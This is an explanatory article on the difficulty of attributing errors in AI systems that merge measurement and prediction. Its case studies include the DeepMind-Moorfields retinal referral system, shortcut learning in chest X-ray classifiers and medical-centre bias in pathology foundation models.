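# When one trained system both reads the data and makes the forecast: risks for oversight and error attribution

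## What it means to merge measurement and prediction

Many AI systems first estimate the state of the world from raw observations, such as pixels or sensor readings, and then use that estimate to make a forecast, a diagnosis or a decision. Engineers long built a separate component for each step, with the first passing a readable result to the second. Increasingly, they train a single neural network to do both, because the combined system has fewer parts to design and is sometimes more accurate. But when the output is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the system misread the data or drew the wrong conclusion from data it had read correctly, because a single network may not produce a readable intermediate result to check.

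A parent takes a child's temperature, sees 39 °C and keeps the child home from school. The thermometer is the *measurement stage*, which turns raw observations into an estimate of the state of the world. The parent's rule about fevers is the *prediction stage*, which turns that estimate into a forecast, diagnosis or decision. The number on the display is the *interface*, the intermediate output that passes from measurement to prediction and that people can inspect if it has a fixed meaning. If the child turns out to be well, the parent can check with a borrowed thermometer. If it reads 36.8 °C, the original thermometer is broken, and if it also reads 39 °C, the rule about fevers needs to be reconsidered.

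A camera could replace all this by filming the child and lighting up either "school" or "home". It may well be right more often than the parent. But when it is wrong, the borrowed thermometer is no help, because the camera never displayed a temperature to compare with the thermometer's reading.

### Splitting the error in two

Write *o* for the observation, *s* for the true state of the world, *h* for the measurement stage and *g* for the prediction stage. The whole system is then

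output = g(h(o))

Let g* be the true relation between the state and the outcome, so that the right answer is g*(s). (Where chance plays a part, g*(s) is the best forecast anyone could make from s.) Adding and subtracting g(s), the forecast that the predictor would make from a perfect measurement, splits the total error:

g(h(o)) − g*(s) = [g(h(o)) − g(s)] + [g(s) − g*(s)]

A perfect instrument would remove the misreading error, g(h(o)) − g(s), but not the predictor error, g(s) − g*(s). *Error attribution* means establishing which stage, or which link between stages, caused a wrong output. Here that means estimating these two errors, which requires an independent record of s and an h(o) in the same units as s, so that one can be substituted for the other.

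*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines measurement error another way. It splits the average loss of a two-stage system and defines the measurement stage's share as the loss that would remain if the best possible predictor used its output. This definition counts only lost information, so a thermometer that always reads exactly two degrees too high has no error, since the predictor can subtract two. *End-to-end training*, which adjusts all the parameters together to reduce the error of the final output, works by the same standard. It corrects a measurement stage that discards useful information, but creates no pressure to correct one that reports the wrong number in a consistent way.

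### Three designs that people confuse

In a *modular pipeline*, engineers build or train the stages separately and join them through an interface with a fixed meaning. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) outlines one for a car on a highway. One module detects vehicles by camera, another detects them by radar, and a third combines their outputs. Other modules find the lanes and choose a manoeuvre, and a controller sets steering and acceleration. Each module may itself be a neural network trained end to end on its own small task, so the use of neural networks does not distinguish a merged system from a modular one.

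With a *jointly trained interface*, developers keep the readable layer in the middle but train the whole system at once, on both the labels for that layer and the final answer. All the information still has to pass through the labelled layer, but joint training can produce leakage, meaning that the layer carries information beyond what its labels are supposed to mean.

A similar design is easy to mistake for this one. In *Autonomous decisions*, an article for their driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) describe a network with a shared trunk and two output branches. One branch gives the driving commands, and the other gives a "sensing state", which contains the positions of road users, lanes and obstacles. People can read the sensing state, but the commands do not pass through it. Such a car could show a pedestrian on its display while computing its steering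 from features that missed her. The sensing branch is useful in training and gives people something to inspect, but it does not guarantee that they can see what the steering depended on.

A *merged system* is trained end to end and has no interface between measurement and prediction whose meaning has been checked. Labeling one block of a network "vision" and another "planning" does not create such an interface. As Glasmachers (2017) pointed out in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, nothing forces a block to learn the role its designer intended, and checking whether it did is itself hard. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) use "end-to-end" more broadly in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, for any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, regardless of how many stages its builders used to train it.

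### Why the outputs cannot show where the fault is

Take any invertible function T, meaning any re-coding that a second function T⁻¹ can undo. Replace the measurement stage h by T∘h, which measures and then re-codes. Replace the prediction stage g by g∘T⁻¹, which undoes the re-coding and then predicts. The new system gives

g(T⁻¹(T(h(o)))) = g(h(o))

for every observation. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) prints the same identity for models that generate data from hidden variables. The two systems have different insides and identical behaviour, so no quantity of test data can tell them apart, and training that looks only at the final error has no reason to prefer one.

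Suppose a river's true level is 5 m and the flood peak is always 1.2 times the level, so the peak will be 6 m. A jointly trained system reads the level as 4 m and multiplies by 1.5, which also gives 6 m. These are *compensating errors*, mistakes in two stages that cancel each other so that the final output looks right. From the true level, the predictor would have forecast 7.5 m, so in the notation above the misreading error is 6 − 7.5 = −1.5 m and the predictor error is 7.5 − 6 = +1.5 m.

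Now the water authority installs a correct gauge. It reads 5 m, the predictor multiplies by 1.5 as before, and the forecast jumps to 7.5 m. Every record the authority has would give it reason to blame the new gauge, since the forecasts were good until it was installed, but the error is in the predictor.

How easily anyone could have caught this beforehand depends on how the misreading varies with the true level. If the system always reads 80% of the true level, then T is multiplication by 0.8, the two mistakes cancel at every level, and the forecasts are always correct. If it instead always reads 1 m too low, the mistakes cancel only at 5 m. At a true level of 8 m, the system reads 7 m and forecasts 10.5 m instead of the correct 9.6 m. Errors of this kind can stay hidden while the river stays near the levels in the training data, and appear under *distribution shift*, a difference between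 the training data and the data the system receives in use.

Even the sizes of the two errors depend partly on a convention. It is equally valid to apply the true relation to the faulty reading, which gives 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 m and makes each error 1.2 m. Both methods show two faults that cancel, but they give different sizes for each fault, so a precise percentage of blame for either stage deserves some suspicion.

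This problem is familiar in hydrology, where many models pass rainfall through a chain of imaginary stores, such as snowpack and soil moisture, and hydrologists tune the whole chain to match the river's measured flow. *Beware of complexity bias* (Janssen and Yang, 2026) recounts that many different settings fit the flow about equally well, and that tuning often settles on physically unrealistic values. Errors in the rainfall data can also bias the settings. Across 401 American river basins, Janssen and Yang found that a popular model with only 15 parameters fitted past flows remarkably well but did much worse on events outside the tuning data. They propose that tuning favours settings that keep more of the model active. For instance, a higher temperature threshold for snow keeps the snow store active more often, which gives the model extra freedom to fit noise. Anyone who read the snow store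 as a measurement of snow would be misled, even though the model's past forecasts looked excellent.

Tuning the model's intermediate values against real measurements as well is the obvious remedy, and it may be worthwhile for error attribution, but the evidence Janssen and Yang cite gives little reason to expect it to improve the forecast. They list several studies that fitted snow cover or soil moisture alongside river flow, and in every one the forecasts of unseen flow stayed about the same or got worse.

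Separate training does not fully protect against compensation either, because engineers tune later stages to suit the typical output of earlier ones. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a captioning system with three parts: a detector that listed words for an image, a language model that wrote candidate captions from the list, and a ranker that chose among them. They paid people to correct the output of one part at a time and reran the rest. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person.

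The experiment is also good evidence for readable interfaces. Fixes to the detector improved the system by 18%, fixes to the language model by 3% and fixes to the ranker by 27%, although the designers had expected the detector to matter most. Nobody could have run this test on a merged system, because people must be able to read and rewrite what passes between the parts.

The new-gauge problem also occurs in medicine. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, examined clinical prediction models used in hospitals that measure the inputs differently, perhaps with tests from different manufacturers. Such a model can do worse in a new setting even when neither test is faulty, because it was fitted to one way of measuring.

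The argument from T shows that infinitely many insides are possible, but real training might still land on the same one each time. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the data determine the network's outputs, and if g neither stretches nor squeezes distances much, retraining gives almost the same middle layer up to rotation, reflection and shift. But Nelson and colleagues distinguish this consistency from a match with the true state of the world. In the river example, if the builders fix the multiplier at 1, every retrained network will read 6 m when the river stands at 5 m. The reading is consistent across retrainings but wrong. To get from consistency to truth, Nelson and colleagues need a further assumption about how the world produces the data. They use it to separate biological differences from laboratory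 artefacts in a model of cell images, so the middle of a network can be recovered, but not from the forecasts alone.

### The case for merging

The best argument for merging is that a designed interface between perception and planning discards information. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A driver can infer the car from the reflection, but a pipeline that reduces the scene to a list of object positions cannot, because the reflection is not an object and never reaches the planner. A pipeline also doesn't usually pass on how uncertain each detection was. The list of things worth detecting is never complete. A ball rolling into a residential street calls for braking, since a child may follow it, while on a highway hard braking may be the greater danger. A pipeline can handle both cases only if the perception team thought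 to detect balls and the planning team thought to distinguish the two kinds of road.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, writes the loss as a formula for speech systems. Let A be the audio, T the transcript (no relation to the re-coding above) and Y the answer to the task. The information lost at the interface is

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. A transcript made from the audio cannot reveal more than the audio does, so this is never negative. For a factual question it is close to zero. For sarcasm it may be large, since the tone of voice is gone.

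Early errors also carry into later steps. In one of Billa's examples, a speech recogniser turned "mountie" into "Amante", which removed the clue that the question was about Canada, and the language model answered New York instead of Toronto. The merged model in Billa's comparison made the same mistake, although a merged system could in principle keep both possible words under consideration until the rest of the sentence made clear which was right.

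A stage tuned to its own target may not serve the final one. Wu and colleagues measured this on a system that finds cars in pairs of camera images. They replaced its depth-estimation model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the car detector on the new output. The detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, probably because the new model was better on nearby points but worse on distant ones, and most cars are distant. End-to-end training addresses this because every adjustment serves the final goal. It also spares people the work of labelling the intermediate results.

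But the same study also shows that separate stages can let researchers find a fault in one stage and repair it there. A pedestrian detector had also got worse in some of the tests. Wu and colleagues could check the depth model by itself, and they saw that it had improved at close range, where they scored pedestrians. So they suspected the detector, which had also been trained on distant pedestrians. When they retrained it on nearby pedestrians only, it scored 34.20 with the better depth model and 30.53 with the old one.

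In theory, a merged model should never do worse than a pipeline, because a large enough network with enough data can compute everything the pipeline computes and more. In practice, data are finite. Billa compared four merged speech models with pipelines that transcribe first and reason afterwards. On recognising emotion, where merging should help, the strongest pipeline scored 51.8% and the best merged model with public weights scored 43.6%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, also a merged model, scored 51.9% on emotion and clearly beat the pipeline on sarcasm, by 68.1% to 60.0%. These models are small or old, and the ranking may have changed since. The results still show that having access to more information does not guarantee that a model uses it.

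Billa's comparison also suggests a way to diagnose a merged system from outside, by building a pipeline around the same language model and comparing the two systems' mistakes. When one merged model and its matching pipeline both misclassified a news story's topic, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. The transcription was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so those mistakes came from the reasoning about the text.

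Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that testing a system's parts separately can take far less data than testing only its final output. A tester who sees only the final output needs on the order of a billion cases to check that the system fails no more than once in a billion. But suppose an accident requires three separate failures at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and that the presence of some failures raises the chance of another by at most 10%. The probability of all three together is then about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and testers can check each part with millions of examples. The 10% limit would not hold if low sun or heavy spray degraded several parts together, or if engineers had tuned the stages around one another's mistakes. The bound is only as reliable as the evidence that failures are nearly independent, and someone has to collect that evidence.

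### Instruments that learn

On the classical view of scientific measurement, an instrument implements a fixed relation between the world and a number. People specify and calibrate this relation in advance, and inference begins after the instrument produces the number. The computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that learned instruments do not follow this order. The training data, the choice of loss function and the design of the model become part of the measuring procedure. Uncertainty about them helps determine what counts as a measurement outcome, as well as limiting what scientists may conclude from it afterwards.

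Every instrument, including the mercury thermometer, has theory built into it. But the maker of a mercury thermometer can state beforehand how expansion relates to temperature, and anyone with ice and boiling water can check it. With a learned instrument, the relation is whatever training happened to produce.

In a follow-up, *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) tried this on real data. She trained two simple models to infer air temperature from different, partly overlapping sets of chemical sensors. The models had similar errors and held up similarly when she added noise, but the gap between their readings changed systematically with the temperature, which would count as a fault in a pair of physical thermometers. The gap was only a few tenths of a degree, and she had picked the sensor sets for the demonstration, so the result shows that the problem can exist but gives little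 indication of how common it is. Still, she proposes a practical test, which is to train several versions of a model and check whether they agree on the quantity. Disagreement is a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, as the earlier example of the river with its multiplier fixed at 1 shows.

A merged system is a harder case than either of Žliobaitė's models, which at least output a temperature. The reading of 4 m could be a wrong measurement of the river's level or a correct one in the system's own units, and nothing inside the system settles which. It becomes an error when people decide that the number should be the level in metres and judge the system by that standard. In a network with no interface, they have not decided this, nor have they agreed on a layer at which to split the network into h and g. The question of which stage failed therefore has no definite answer until someone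 decides what the network's internal values are supposed to mean.

This suggests three questions to ask about any system, whether it reads eye scans, forecasts the weather or drives a car. Could people locate the error by comparing a readable intermediate result with an independent record of the true state? Could they fix it in one stage, or did the fix disrupt the other stage, as the new gauge did? How much did separating the stages reduce accuracy, and how much interface labelling and engineering work did it require?

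## Eye scans: one network or two

In 2018, researchers at the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London published a system that decides how urgently a patient needs to see a retina specialist. They built it from two networks joined by a colour-coded map that doctors can read, and they trained a single network on the same cases for comparison. The two-network system failed badly on another manufacturer's scanner, and they fixed it by retraining only the network that makes the map.

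The system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made from reflected near-infrared light, much as ultrasound images are made from reflected sound. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, point out that scans differ for two unrelated reasons: scanners vary in contrast, resolution and noise, and the same disease looks different from patient to patient. A single network has to handle every combination of the two, so they used a separate network for each kind of variation.

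### From scan to map to referral

The segmentation network is the measurement stage, and it labels every point in the scan with one of 15 classes. Twelve are tissues or signs of disease, such as fluid inside the retina, and three are image faults, such as the gap left by a blink. Ophthalmologists traced the classes by hand on 877 training scans. They traced only about three of the 128 slices in each scan, which took about as much work as tracing 21 full scans.

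The classification network is the prediction stage. It receives only the map, not the scan, and chooses among urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral and observation only. It was trained on maps of 14,884 scans, whose labels came from an automated search of clinical notes and a review by eye-care staff. Nobody could have traced that many scans by hand, so the segmentation network made the maps. This made compensating errors possible, because the classification network could learn to allow for the segmentation network's habitual mistakes.

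Some parts of a scan are too blurred for anyone to be sure what tissue they show. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five copies of the segmentation network, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. Each copy produces its own map, five copies of the classification network classify each map, and the system averages the 25 results. The maps agree where the image is clear but may differ where it is ambiguous, so a doctor can look through them to see which region is in doubt.

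In one scan with a weak signal, some of the copies marked a small hole in the retina where there was none, and the system's advice was split between "normal" and "routine referral". A doctor looking at the maps could see the false hole and discard the advice. In another case, an 84-year-old man needed only a routine referral, but the system recommended an urgent one. Its map showed material under the retina that suggested abnormal blood vessels had grown there in the past. A doctor could check whether that material is really in the scan and, if so, whether it justifies an urgent referral.

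De Fauw and colleagues suggested that disagreement among the maps could serve as an automatic quality check, but they did not measure how often such disagreement coincided with a wrong referral. As with Žliobaitė's learned thermometers, agreement is weak evidence that the maps are right, since five copies trained on the same tracings can share a mistake.

### The single network did equally well

The two-network system chose the wrong referral for 55 of 997 new patients, an error rate of 5.5%. De Fauw and colleagues judged each decision against the final diagnosis in the patient's later records. The two best of eight human experts had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the scan.

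The single network also had an error rate of 5.5%. It had almost the same design as the classification network, but it took raw scans as input and learned from the same 14,884 cases. Requiring all the information to pass through a readable map therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy. The paper's statistical test could have missed a small reduction, since it would have counted any error rate between 3.9% and 7.3% as no different from 5.5%.

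The test conditions were not perfectly equal and mostly favoured the two-network system. That system averaged 25 results, while the single network averaged five. De Fauw and colleagues also gave the single network the settings they had chosen for the classification network, but a network that reads raw scans might have done better with others.

The result also weakens one of their arguments for separation. They wrote that end-to-end networks typically need millions of labelled scans, but their end-to-end network matched the two-network system with fewer than 15,000 and no hand-traced maps. On the original scanner, separation produced a readable map but required some hand tracing and did not improve referrals.

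### The new scanner

The original scans came from a Topcon machine. De Fauw and colleagues then collected scans of 116 patients taken with a Heidelberg Spectralis, which produces higher-contrast images. The unmodified system chose the wrong referral for 54 of the 116 patients (46.6%).

The Spectralis captures the tissue beneath the retina more sharply, and the maps showed that the segmentation network had labelled some of this detail as extra layers of retina. In the example that De Fauw and colleagues print, the five copies also produced very different maps. Anyone who knows what a retina looks like could have seen that the measurement had failed, without waiting to learn the patient's diagnosis.

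Ophthalmologists then traced slices from 152 Spectralis scans, and the team retrained the segmentation network on these and the original 877, leaving the classification network unchanged. Wrong referrals fell from 54 to 4, an error rate of 3.4%. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the odd-looking maps, because only the segmentation network had changed. The classification network could avoid the 50 extra errors once it received better maps.

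The repair could have backfired, as the new river gauge did. It didn't, probably because both versions of the segmentation network learned to match maps drawn by ophthalmologists, and neither learned from referrals. With joint training, as in some of the concept bottleneck models discussed later, the network's maps would have been more likely to drift away from the ophthalmologists' maps.

With only 116 patients, four errors are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the result does not show that the system worked better on the Spectralis than on the Topcon. These patients may also have been easier to judge, since five specialists who had the clinical notes as well as the scans made only two to four errors each. However, the fall from 54 errors to 4 is far too large to be due to chance.

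A smaller trial on a third make of scanner, the Zeiss Cirrus, is less convincing. The original system made ten errors on 61 scans (16.4%), and retraining with six traced scans reduced this to six errors (9.8%).

### The missing comparison

The paper's methods and supplement show that De Fauw and colleagues trained and tested the single network only on Topcon scans. The paper therefore does not test whether only the two-network system could adapt to a new scanner.

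| Scanner | Test cases | Two networks, original training | Two networks, segmentation retrained | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 997 | 5.5% | – | 5.5% |
| Spectralis | 116 | 46.6% | 3.4% | no result |
| Cirrus | 61 | 16.4% | 9.8% | no result |

A fair test would have run the single network on the 116 Spectralis patients, retrained it with a similar amount of specialist effort, and tested it again. The single network might have recovered fully after retraining on a few hundred Spectralis scans with referral labels. The repaired segmentation network also had a new short branch of layers for each scanner, which converts that scanner's images to a common form, and a single network could have had these branches too.

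The repair required no new training scans with referral labels, as De Fauw and colleagues stress, but they also used 112 other Spectralis scans to choose the design of the repaired network. The methods section describes these scans as hand-traced, while a table in the supplement lists them as having referral labels. If the table is right, referral labels from the new scanner influenced the repair, though only through design choices.

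It is also not obvious that tracing takes less work than referral labelling. A hospital can extract many referral labels from its records, whereas tracing takes an ophthalmologist's time and, in this study, a senior colleague's review. But tracing can start on the day the scanner arrives, while a reliable referral label may have to wait until doctors know what was wrong with the patient.

Another method, unsupervised domain adaptation, adjusts a network using unlabelled images from the new machine. *International Multi-Centre Validation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) applies this method to a classifier that separates normal from abnormal retinal development, using OCT instruments from four manufacturers. So it may be possible to repair a network with few or no new labels even without a readable map, although a map makes it easier to see what needs repairing.

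### What the map leaves out

The map gives each point a single label, which De Fauw and colleagues conceded might omit information needed for other diagnoses. They suggested giving each point several labels or adding continuous values for features such as inflammation. They chose the 15 classes to distinguish the diagnoses that mattered for referral at Moorfields, so the equal error rates show only that the map was sufficient for that purpose.

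Two years later, many of the same researchers took on a harder task. Age-related macular degeneration damages central vision, and its "wet" form can do so quickly. Yim, Chopra and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting conversion to wet age-related macular degeneration using deep learning*, tried to forecast whether patients with the wet form in one eye would develop it in the other within six months. This time, the system combined two models' forecasts, one made from a tissue map and the other from the raw scan. O'hEineachain (2020), in *Using AI to predict AMD progression*, explains that the raw scan was used because the map left out some possible warning signs, such as the reflectivity of tissues and a type of deposit called reticular pseudodrusen.

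The combined system did better than five of six experts, but its forecasts were still unreliable. One setting correctly cleared 90% of the scans that were not followed by wet disease, but caught only 34% of those that were. A more sensitive setting caught 80% but correctly cleared only 55%.

Adding the raw scan made errors harder to trace. Doctors can still use the maps to follow changes in the eye over time, as *Using AI to predict retinal disease progression* (Yim et al., 2020) describes, but part of the forecast no longer depends on them, just as the steering commands in Mobileye's design do not pass through the display. If only the raw-scan model gives a warning, the map may not show why. The system would also be harder to adapt to a new scanner than in 2018, because retracing tissue would fix only the map-based half. VentureBeat's *DeepMind claims its AI predicts macular degeneration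 more accurately than experts* notes that the researchers had tested the system on only one type of scanner.

### The referral system outside the hospital

Sharma, Hussain and colleagues tested the Moorfields-DeepMind referral model on patients from British optometry practices between 2021 and 2023 (*Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*, 2025). The model could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants. The trial's full report, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025), explains that the model supported scanners from two manufacturers, and that 30% of the images from those scanners had an unsuitable size or format. The option to retrain one stage for a new scanner helps only if someone does so for the scanners that practices own.

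On the scans it could process, the model caught 96% of the patients who needed a referral but correctly cleared only 20% of those who did not. The trial had few patients who did not need a referral, so the true rate for them could be anywhere from 8% to 37%, which is poor even at the upper end.

Most of the unnecessary referrals seem to have come from the model's built-in referral rules, which were stricter than clinical practice, though its diagnoses were imperfect too. Misread scans from unfamiliar practices seem to explain fewer of them. Sharma and colleagues first compared the model with clinicians, who also considered the patient's history and preferences. In an analysis added after the trial, they compared it with its own referral rules instead. By those rules, every referral it recommended was correct, and its rate of detecting the right diagnosis rose from 68% to 83%.

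This error attribution was useful, and it did not depend on the tissue maps. Sharma and colleagues compared the final outputs with two standards. Testers could do the same with a single network if its developers had written down the rules they wanted it to follow.

### Newer models and the same problem

Changing scanners still causes problems. *AA-OCTSeg* (2026), which proposes a new segmentation method, describes performance across devices as one of the main difficulties in the field. *SD-RetinaNet* (2025) tried to separate the look of a device's images from the anatomy they show. When it was trained only on Spectralis scans and tested on other makes, its best Dice score for marking diseased areas was 0.45, and the competing methods scored lower. Dice measures overlap with a hand-drawn map on a scale from 0 to 1.

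Foundation models, which developers train on a large collection of images and then adapt to many tasks, may help. *MIRAGE* (2025) compares one with specialised segmentation networks. The best specialist was about as good on ordinary tests of OCT segmentation, but when the test scans came from a different dataset, the foundation model scored 0.91 and the best specialist 0.61. A stronger measurement stage may therefore need less repair when conditions change, at least for some tissues and datasets.

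People can also use a map to check the measurement before trusting any diagnosis based on it. *Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Geographic Atrophy* reports such a check for patches of dead retinal tissue. Its algorithm scored 0.83 against hand-drawn outlines on Spectralis scans and 0.82 on Cirrus scans.

Many systems built on foundation models have no such map. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, studied one that works from fundus photographs, which are flat colour pictures of the back of the eye. She kept the foundation model fixed and trained simple classifiers on the numbers it produced from Canon photographs, then tested them on photographs from a Nikon. The system has two separate stages, but nobody can read the numbers that pass between them.

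The effect depended heavily on the disease. For detecting diabetic retinopathy, the score was 0.940 on the Canon and 0.946 on the Nikon, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For haemorrhages, it fell from 0.804 on the Canon to 0.569 on the Nikon, although both figures are uncertain because there were few cases. More of the Nikon photographs were inadequate (18.6%, against 8.8% for the Canon), mostly because they missed the right area of the eye. If a haemorrhage lies outside the picture, neither stage is at fault for missing it, and retraining will not help. Tang could not separate the effect of the camera from the effect of poor photographs.

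Tang's detailed results do allow one piece of error attribution without a readable interface. To grade the severity of diabetic retinopathy, she chose a classifier made of decision trees because it did best on Canon validation images. Its agreement with the specialists' grades fell from 0.692 on the Canon to 0.527 on the Nikon, on a scale where 0 is chance. A support vector machine using the same numbers from the same foundation model rose from 0.635 to 0.705. Those numbers must still have contained enough information to grade the Nikon photographs, so much of the trees' failure came from how they used it. Choosing the classifier by its accuracy on the Canon had led to the wrong choice, and replacing the prediction stage would have helped in this case, though Tang found no classifier that solved the problem across all the diseases.

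## X-ray classifiers that rely on the wrong features

Most networks that diagnose disease from X-rays are merged systems. They turn an image directly into a probability of disease, without an intermediate output like the tissue map in the Moorfields eye system. Researchers have repeatedly found that such networks rely on things that are not signs of disease, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, or the general look of one hospital's images. Many of these networks had scored well in testing.

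### Any feature that predicts the label will do

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

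At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Training rewards a network for predicting the label, which all three rules do, and nothing in the pictures indicates which rule the designers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues add that the most common loss function for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. They also say that standard networks do not have to form intermediate results that people can interpret.

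An ordinary test does not expose the problem. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, so a shortcut that works in the training set works in the test set too.

Shortcuts are also hard to classify under the earlier distinction between misreading errors and predictor errors. The star network could have measured position perfectly and still been useless, because its designers wanted it to measure shape. If it had passed on a readable description of the shape, someone could have compared it with the picture. A merged network outputs only "star", and a correct "star" looks the same whether the network used shape or position.

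### Pneumonia models that could recognise the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana, all in the United States. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling there also counted possible pneumonia more liberally.

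The team trained a standard image network on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did better on a mixture of X-rays from two hospitals than on X-rays from either hospital alone. Recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one, but in the mixture it separates a group with a lot of pneumonia from a group with very little. To test how far this alone would go, Zech and colleagues ranked patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate and got an AUC of 0.861.

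The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

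This shows that the images contain the information, but not that the pneumonia model used it. The 2026 review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* makes the same distinction between encoding a cue and relying on it, and recommends testing for reliance by changing the cue while keeping the clinical content the same. Zech and colleagues had run a similar test by varying their training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

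| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. A developer who saw only those scores would have chosen the model that relied most on the shortcut. Scores on the Indiana data seem to fall as the others rise, but this is less certain because that data contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

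A model can also learn a shortcut and something useful at the same time. In the first experiment, the model trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than the models trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725), although with only 39 cases the differences could be due to chance.

A classifier trained at a single hospital can still rely on the wrong features. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

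### COVID-19 models outside their source hospitals

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and some took all their positive cases from one collection and all their negatives from another. Any feature that reliably distinguished the two collections then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind to see what the models had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021). According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they made small changes to a representative design and audited hundreds of versions.

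The models still performed well on unseen images from the original sources. On images from other hospital systems, their accuracy fell by half, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the three researchers worked. The researchers then trained models on a second dataset, which seemed less likely to contain shortcuts because it came from a single region, but these models lost a similar amount of accuracy on outside data. The networks had relied on the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image and the position of the patient.

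A model that uses only the lungs in an image can also lose accuracy on images from unfamiliar machines or patients, so the fall in accuracy alone would not have proved that the models used shortcuts. The team therefore had to identify particular features and test them, using methods that medical auditors have since adopted.

### Have larger models reduced the problem?

Foundation models have reduced reliance on the wrong features in some tests, but none has eliminated it, and a larger model is not always better. Much of the recent evidence comes from pathology, where models examine images of stained tissue. Laboratories differ in how they stain and scan the tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models and found that one could predict the medical centre from their internal numbers more accurately than the type of cancer.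 When classifiers built on these models got the cancer type wrong, the errors came specifically from confusion with images of other cancers from the same centre.

More training data seems to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an analysis of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which robustness correlated with the amount of training data at 0.69. No model was fully robust, and correcting both the images and the models' internal numbers did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

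Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, propose a more detailed measure. For each small piece of tissue, let *a* be its average distance, in the model's internal numbers, to the five nearest pieces with the same diagnosis from a different centre. Let *b* be the average distance to the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same centre. The margin is

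(b − a) / (b + a)

which is positive when the diagnosis matters more than the centre. On the largest of their three tissue datasets, the median margin was positive for 13 of 20 models and negative for seven. Even for Virchow2, which tied for the highest median (0.20), the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of the pieces.

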